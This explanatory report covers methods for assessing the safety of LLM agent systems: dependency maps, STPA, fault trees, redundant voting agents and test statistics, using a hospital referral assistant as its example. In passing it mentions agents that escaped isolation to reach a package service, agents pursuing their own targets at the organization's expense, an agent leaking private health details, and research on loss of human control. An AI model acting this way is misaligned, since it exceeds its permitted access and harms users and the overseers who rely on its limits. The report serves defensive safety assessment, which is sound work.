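The best-known argument that coupling leads to harm comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He identified two dangerous features of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling lets trouble spread before people have time to stop it. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of Perrow's book, the combination in Perrow's theory makes a major accident more likely over time, whatever people do to increase safety. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design.

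On this view, counting links is relevant, but it doesn't measure how much time people have to step in or how well they understand the system. If one version of the referral assistant saves referrals immediately and another holds them for a day so that a nurse can cancel them, both could have the same map and the same propagation cost, but only the first is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The theory is also a reason to be wary of adding checkers, since each one makes the system more complicated and may encourage people to take more risks.

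Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow's theory fits the accident record badly. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but commercial aircraft have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Perrow put manufacturing in the least dangerous group, though many oil refineries have high accident rates. Perrow had also admitted that the classification might be circular, because a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents may have influenced how coupled Perrow judged it to be. Maps of AI products drawn after an incident have the same weakness, because knowing what failed may influence which components the mapmaker judges to be coupled.

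Their deeper objection is that accidents come from inadequate control and can happen without any component failing. Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded, they produced a brief false signal, as expected. The software treated this as a sign of landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, but nothing prevented the early shutdown.

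Leveson and colleagues argue that safety depends on constraints that the whole system must enforce, such as "never stop the engines before landing." Counting links can't show whether a system enforces these constraints, because a link that blocks a dangerous action counts the same as one that allows it.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gave agents tool results that looked normal but contained wrong numbers. Without protection, 74.0% of the answers were wrong, compared with 1.7% when the code running the tools withheld values that failed a check. Warning the agent worked much less well unless its prompt also allowed it to answer "cannot be determined." The agent depended on the tool in every version, so a dependency map that omitted the check would have shown no improvement. The protected agents mostly avoided errors by declining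 to answer, which made them safer but not more useful.

Leveson and colleagues call Perrow's attention to coupling a substantial contribution. They recommend decoupling as one way to make systems safer and credit it for much of the safety of air traffic control, which keeps aircraft well apart and limits handovers between sectors. But they argue that "coupling" is too vague unless an engineer specifies the kind, such as timing, control or data coupling. For AI systems, that favours a map over a single total for coupling, with each link labelled by kind and by the dangerous actions it allows or prevents.

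### Which AI systems suit the method

The case for applying the engineering evidence is strongest for a fixed pipeline. Suppose the help desk always retrieves, writes and checks in that order, and the retailer runs the model on its own servers. Software can then extract most of the links between components, and the components change only when the retailer changes them. The code that joins them is much like the code in the Apache study, so the finding that components in loops have more bugs should apply to it with little adjustment. Many of the incidents in Paul and Nandy's collection, such as timeouts and mismatched data types, were ordinary software faults. But the software studies didn't include prompts or language models, so we can't conclude from them that a prompt in a loop is more likely to cause errors.

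The ranking below is a judgement of how well the method fits each kind of system, based on how many of the four assumptions hold. It does not measure how safe the systems are.

| Rank | Kind of system | What a dependency map can offer |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Fixed pipeline with models the company runs itself | A nearly complete map, and scores worth comparing between versions |
| **2** | Fixed pipeline with hosted models | A lasting map, but measurements that need repeating when a model changes |
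| **3** | One agent with a fixed set of tools | A list of everything the agent can reach, but not what it will do |
| **4** | Several agents with fixed roles that decide when to call one another | Possible paths and shared components, but a score that may be high whatever the agents do |
| **5** | Agents that write a new workflow for each task | A separate map for each script, if someone checks it before it runs |
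| **6** | Agents that add tools, recruit outside agents or reorganize themselves during a run | A record of past runs, and a check on the outer limits of the agents' access |

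## Using a dependency map in a safety assessment

Safety assessors get more from a dependency map by starting with a particular harm and working backwards than by scoring the whole system. The map can show the routes by which an error could cause that harm and where the error could be stopped. Assessors need test results to learn how often the harm will happen.

### From a wrong entry back to its causes

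The assessment has seven steps.

1. Define the harm clearly enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Trace every route by which an error could reach the action that does the harm.
3. Mark the barriers on each route, meaning anything that can block the action.
4. Look for causes that could defeat several barriers at once, or cause an error and also hide it.
5. Test the links where an error would do the most harm and meet the fewest barriers.
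6. Remove routes or add barriers.
7. Measure again, because a new barrier can fail too.

Suppose the harm being assessed for the hospital's referral assistant is a wrong entry in a patient's record, such as an urgent case marked as routine. The original map left the record outside the boundary, but the assessor has to bring it inside to see what can change it. The record writer can change it, as intended. Suppose the tool executor can change it too, because its password also gives it write access.

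| Where the error starts | Route to the record | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| **Router picks the wrong specialty** | Planner, checker, record writer | Checker |
| **Retriever finds outdated rules** | Planner, checker, record writer | Checker |
| **Tool executor returns a wrong waiting time** | Memory, planner, checker, record writer | Checker |
| **Planner marks an urgent case as routine** | Checker, record writer | Checker |
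| **Record writer opens the wrong patient's record** | Direct | None |
| **Tool executor edits a record itself** | Direct | None |

Four of the six routes rely on the checker alone, and the other two have no barrier. The checker is also weaker than it appears in the table. It reads only the draft, so it can't detect whether the draft follows last year's rules. It may share a base model with the planner, and so miss the planner's mistakes.

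Testing should therefore start with the checker, using errors the planner makes naturally. The hospital can close one route by giving the tool executor a read-only password. Before the record writer saves, a few lines of ordinary code could compare the patient number in the doctor's letter with the number on the open record and block the save if they differ.

Neither change helps when the planner misjudges urgency. Letting the checker read the doctor's letter might help, or a nurse could review each draft. The hospital should measure how many errors the nurse catches in drafts the checker has already approved, because those are the errors the checker missed, and a nurse may look less carefully at an approved draft.

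Barriers can work very well, as Paul and Nandy's circuit breaker did in their test system, but a coupling score doesn't distinguish an effective barrier from a useless one. Adding the patient-number check to the seven-component map as an eighth component lowers the propagation cost from 63.3% (31 of 49 cells) to 60.9% (39 of 64), and the drop would be the same if the check approved everything.

In a larger system, a program could search the graphs from Wang and colleagues' analyser for routes that reach a dangerous tool without an approval step.

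### Adding STPA and fault trees

The table of routes covers only the harm the assessor started with and the components on the map. Two of safety engineering's older methods for finding hazards fill different gaps.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, in line with Leveson's theory. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, lists STPA's five steps. Analysts identify the losses to prevent, diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets, find control actions that could be unsafe, work out why those might happen, and write safety requirements to prevent them.

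To find the unsafe control actions, analysts ask four questions about each command. Here they are for the command to save a referral.

| Could harm follow if the command... | Example |
|---|---|
| **is missing?** | The checker rejects a sound draft, nobody notices, and the patient never gets an appointment |
| **is given?** | The draft names the wrong clinic |
| **comes at the wrong time?** | The assistant saves the referral just before an important test result arrives |
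| **stops too soon or lasts too long?** | The save stops halfway, leaving the new clinic beside the old urgency rating |

The missing referral could be the worst of these, and the table of routes left it out because it began with a wrong entry.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the treatment in its email to colleagues, although every tool worked correctly.

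Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected and what they value, such as privacy, and treat losing any of these things as a harm to prevent. They then turn the requirements for preventing these harms into rules that software can enforce. For instance, an email must leave out private details of events that its recipient isn't attending. A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and block it, allow it or ask the user. It could also require a call, such as an email to every attendee after an event changes.

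Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model of the system. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found ways to leak private data. With them, it found none in any sequence of steps up to a fixed length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The researchers hadn't yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent, and their guarantee depends on private data being labeled correctly.

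The hospital could use a similar rule, that the record writer may save only the exact draft the checker approved.

A fault tree begins with one bad event and works down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models use fault trees, includes 126 trees that average 140 nodes each. The hospital's tree for a wrong entry could start with three branches: the assistant produces a bad draft and the checker approves it, the record writer opens the wrong record, or the tool executor edits a record.

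The dependency map doesn't show the "and" in the first branch. But assessors who see the "and" may multiply the planner's and checker's separate error rates, which underestimates the probability that both fail if the two share blind spots. The assessor has to add the shared cause to the tree or measure how often the checker misses the planner's own errors.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each component's possible failures in a table and work out the effects of each. A component's column in the visibility matrix is a useful first list of places to look for those effects.

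In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company and chose not to use fault trees or FMEA. They argue that these methods trace accidents to failed components and miss hazards that arise from interactions, and that fault trees assume a clear triggering event. These are good reasons to choose STPA for a gradual loss of human control. They matter less for a wrong entry in a record, which happens at a definite moment. An assessor can also include an interaction in a fault tree, such as "the draft follows old rules and the checker has no access to the rules."

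One study used STPA alongside two related methods. The researchers applied one of the related methods to published safety policies and laws, and found a named authority that could expand an AI system's deployment but none that could restrict it. Such an authority may exist without being public. A dependency map would be a poor way to find this kind of gap, because a missing controller has no row or column in the map.

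Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts using STPA would plausibly find different hazards from the same sources. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies the amount of work required as the main limit on this kind of analysis. The paper applies STPA to AI tools that help with hazard analysis and finds hazards in the tools themselves, such as emailing a report before anyone has resolved its validation errors. A hospital that used a language model to save time on the analysis would have to guard against these hazards.

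| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Coupling scores** | A dependency map | What the harm is, and whether a link allows or prevents it |
| **STPA** | A list of losses, a model of who controls what, and a lot of expert time | How often anything happens |
| **Fault tree** | One clearly defined bad event and its possible causes | Other harms, gradual changes, and shared causes nobody added |
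| **FMEA** | A list of components and the ways each can fail | Combinations of failures, and harm without a failed component |

For the referral assistant, a sensible combination is a short STPA to choose the harms, the dependency map to trace routes to them, and a fault tree for the worst one or two. Coupling scores are optional and can at most help decide which components to examine first.

### The Gradient Institute's guidance

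The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, published *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* in July 2025 with support from the Australian government. The report is for organizations that control all the agents in a system. Its central warning is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone, and it describes six ways such a group can fail. The last column of the table below adds where an assessor might look for each failure on a dependency map.

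| Failure mode | What happens | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| **Cascading reliability failures** | Later agents accept an earlier agent's mistake and build on it | Long routes without barriers |
| **Communication failures** | Agents misread, lose or ignore information | Links that carry free text |
| **Monoculture collapse** | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | Shared models |
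| **Conformity bias** | Agents reinforce one another's errors | Agents that read one another's answers |
| **Deficient theory of mind** | An agent misjudges what another knows or needs | Blank cells where information ought to pass |
| **Mixed motive dynamics** | Agents pursue their own targets at the organization's expense | Shared resources, plus each agent's instructions |

The guidance recommends testing in stages that only gradually increase the risk to people. A team would begin with simple simulations, move to an isolated but realistic copy of the system, run a small pilot with extra supervision, and then monitor the full product. The guidance warns that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear later. At each stage, the team should compare its agents with a baseline, such as a single agent or a human team doing the same work.

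The guidance also suggests multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. If the assistant makes a wrong entry in 0.5% of simulated referrals and the factor is 4, the hospital should plan for 2%. But the guidance gives no method for calculating the factor, and if the simulation produced no failures, any multiple of the observed rate would be zero. It makes more sense to multiply the highest failure rate that is plausible given the test results.

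The guidance recommends reducing risk by controlling what an agent can do instead of trying to perfect its reasoning, for example by requiring a person's approval before it transfers money. This approach fits well with a map of permissions and barriers. The guidance doesn't cover how to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on what the organization uses the agents for.

### Adding redundant agents

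An obvious safeguard against one agent's mistakes is to run three and take a majority vote. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) presents a way to estimate whether this helps, and tests it on a system that extracts a substance's official hazard statements from European Chemicals Agency pages.

They first tested each agent separately and calculated an interval for its probability of failure. The interval covers a range of reasonable starting assumptions, which matter a great deal when there are few tests. The researchers then entered the intervals into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node's probability depends on the nodes that feed into it. The network includes the rule that combines the agents' answers, and this rule can fail too:

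System failure = V + (1 − V) × A

If the voting step fails 5% of the time and at least two of the three agents fail together 4% of the time, the system fails 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.8% of the time. Improving the agents can't bring the system's failure rate below the voting step's 5%.

The researchers tested each of three models on nine substances, ten times per substance, and lost three runs to technical errors. They assumed that 80% of real requests would be for substances with more than one hazard statement, which were harder, and that voting would fail once in 1,000 requests.

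| Configuration | Failures in tests | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-3B** | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| **Majority vote, predicted from the agents** | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| **Majority vote, from its own results** | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

Voting protected the system against its weakest model but didn't clearly beat the best one. If the voting step failed 5% of the time, the predicted range would rise to 8.3–10.8%, about the same as using Gemini alone. A team should therefore compare a redundant system with its best single agent, not with the average of the three.

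The only failure in the voted results came from a fallback that the network didn't include. One of Gemini's calls was lost, so the remaining two models had to agree, and one of them omitted a hazard statement. This is a good reason to put fallbacks on a dependency map and test them like any other component.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because ten runs on one substance aren't ten independent tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance only once, the intervals were 0.4–33.5% for the best model and 4.8–40.7% for voting. Nine substances are too few to tell which is better.

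The allowance for shared causes covers only failures that hit all three models at once, and it is set as a share of the best model's failures. Because the best model hardly ever failed, even the maximum allowance raises the top of the predicted range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The allowance doesn't cover cases where the two weaker models make the same mistake and outvote the best one. That didn't happen in these tests, but the two models failed on so few substances that the lack of overlap could easily be chance.

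Using three planners would also not protect the hospital from a router error, because all three would receive it. The method is still useful alongside a map, which shows the routes, while the tests provide the probabilities. The width of the interval shows how uncertain the team still is.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the referral assistant completes 300 test runs without a wrong entry. If wrong entries occur independently with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

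p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, p is 1.0%. The last column below assumes that the hospital handles 20,000 referrals a year.

| Runs without a wrong entry | Highest plausible rate | Wrong entries per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| **300** | 1% | 200 |
| **3,000** | 0.1% | 20 |
| **30,000** | 0.01% | 2 |

An assistant that makes a wrong entry once in 1,000 referrals would pass the 300-run test 74% of the time. With the safety factor of 4 from the earlier example, the hospital would have to plan for an error rate of up to 4%.

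Even the 1% figure assumes that the runs are independent. If the hospital ran 30 letters ten times each, and the assistant always handled the same letter the same way, the hospital would have only 30 independent tests, and the highest plausible rate would be 9.5%.

Assessors can learn more from the same effort by measuring each barrier on the errors that got past the previous one. If the planner errs on 10% of referrals, the checker misses 60% of those errors, and a nurse misses 10% of the errors the checker missed, the rate of wrong entries by this route is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.6%. The rates can be multiplied because each miss rate was measured on the errors left by the previous stage, which would not be true if the hospital had tested the nurse on ordinary drafts.

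In its guidance, the Gradient Institute recommends looking for rare failures by deliberately trying to break the system rather than by running it endlessly under ordinary conditions. This can uncover a dangerous route quickly, but it doesn't show how often real use would trigger it.

### Testing whether a score predicts failure

Anyone who claims that a coupling score predicts unsafe failures should test the claim on failures that haven't happened yet.

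1. Write down what counts as an unsafe failure, how long the test will last and who will judge the outcomes. The judges shouldn't know the scores.
2. Fix the score in advance, including the boundary and grain of the maps and the threshold for a warning.
3. Make the same predictions from size alone. For agents, this means run size. For whole products, it could be the number of components and the amount of code.
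4. Repeat the prediction with rewired maps that keep each component's number of links, as in Zhao's degree-matched control.
5. Test on products from teams and tasks that played no part in developing the score.
6. Report every warning, including false alarms, and every failure the score missed.

The researchers should also record how much checking each product receives, since extra checking can make an accurate warning look wrong.

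Suppose 200 products enter the test and 20 have an unsafe failure within a year. The coupling score flags 40 products and catches 12 of the failures, so 28 of its 40 warnings (70%) are false alarms. Size alone also flags 40 products and catches 10 failures. The difference of two could easily be chance. Even if size caught no failures that the score missed, the score would have to catch at least six that size missed for the difference to be significant on a standard significance test.

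A useful study would need hundreds of products, or products that fail often. Researchers could have more failures to analyze if they counted near misses, such as a wrong entry that a nurse caught just before the assistant saved it. They would have to decide this before the study began, and the result would apply to near misses and actual harm together.

### Claims a map can support

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A dependency map can be good evidence for some of the claims in that argument but is no use for others.

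| Claim | Can a map support it? | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| **We considered every known route to the patient's record** | Yes | Evidence for blank cells, a full list of permissions and a second mapper |
| **Every one of those routes passes a barrier** | Yes | Tests showing that the barriers work |
| **We retested everything this change could affect** | Yes | A map that matches the current version |
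| **Our tests used every link between components** | Yes | Records of which links each test used |
| **The barriers fail independently** | No, but a shared component can cast doubt on it | Tests of all the barriers on the same errors |
| **Wrong entries occur less than once in 10,000 referrals** | No | Enough realistic tests or records from use |

The first claim covers only known routes. OpenAI's engineers could have claimed to have considered every known route between their isolated agents, and the agents would still have found the package service.

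Aviation has a precedent for the claim about tests. A handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, treats the analysis of data and control coupling in aircraft software as a measure of how completely the combined components have been tested. The referral assistant has eight direct links, so tests that use only six of them would cover 75%. Full coverage would show that the hospital had tried every link at least once, but not that every link was safe.

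To decide what to retest, the assessor can read down the changed component's column in the visibility matrix. A change to the checker could affect only the checker and the record writer. A change to the retriever could affect everything except the router, so the hospital should test nearly the whole assistant again.

A dependency map alone cannot support a claim about failure probability. The two checkers compared earlier had identical maps, but one let through 2% bad referrals and the other 6%. If a safety case needs a failure probability, the map can only help assessors decide what to measure.

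### When to draw a new map

A map and the measurements based on it go out of date for different reasons. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend repeating their assessment whenever a model version, a prompt or the mix of requests changes. The Gradient Institute's guidance says that an agent needs retesting after any software update, and that rewording its prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent.

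| Change | Draw a new map? | Repeat the measurements? |
|---|---|---|
| **New component, tool or outside agent** | Yes | Yes |
| **Different permissions** | Yes | On the routes this affects |
| **New shared store, account or supplier** | Yes | Yes |
| **Barrier removed, moved or given a new fallback** | Yes | Yes |
| **New model version** | Check for shared models and tools that the old version never used | Yes |
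| **Edited prompt or setting** | Only if it adds or removes a link | Yes |
| **New kinds of user or request** | Usually not, but review the list of harms | Yes |
| **Incident or trace that reveals an unmapped link** | Yes, and look for similar links elsewhere | Yes |

If the hospital edits the planner's prompt every week, retesting the entire assistant each time would be impractical. The hospital could run a short test on old letters after each edit. Because small changes can add up, it could also do the full assessment on a fixed schedule, or sooner if the short test shows a clear change.

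### What standards and laws require

The closest current requirement is in ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European security standard for AI. It requires developers and operators to maintain "a comprehensive inventory of their assets," including their interdependencies and connectivity. They must also assess the risks of the permissions they give an AI system and manage any security risks that arise when they add or update a setting. The standard recommends logging changes to system prompts and repeating security tests after a major update. It doesn't specify a matrix or a coupling score, and because it covers security, a company could meet it without tracing how ordinary mistakes spread.

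The EU's AI Act requires something similar in the technical documentation for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to explain how software components "build on or feed into each other" and, where applicable, how the system interacts with other hardware and software. It must also describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime. The annex doesn't require a coupling score, and a data-flow diagram with a few pages of text might be enough, even if it left out permissions and shared models.

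Those rules don't yet apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027, as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I, the date is August 2, 2028. Companies that follow the Act's official technical standards will be presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The rest could still specify how detailed the description of a system's components must be.
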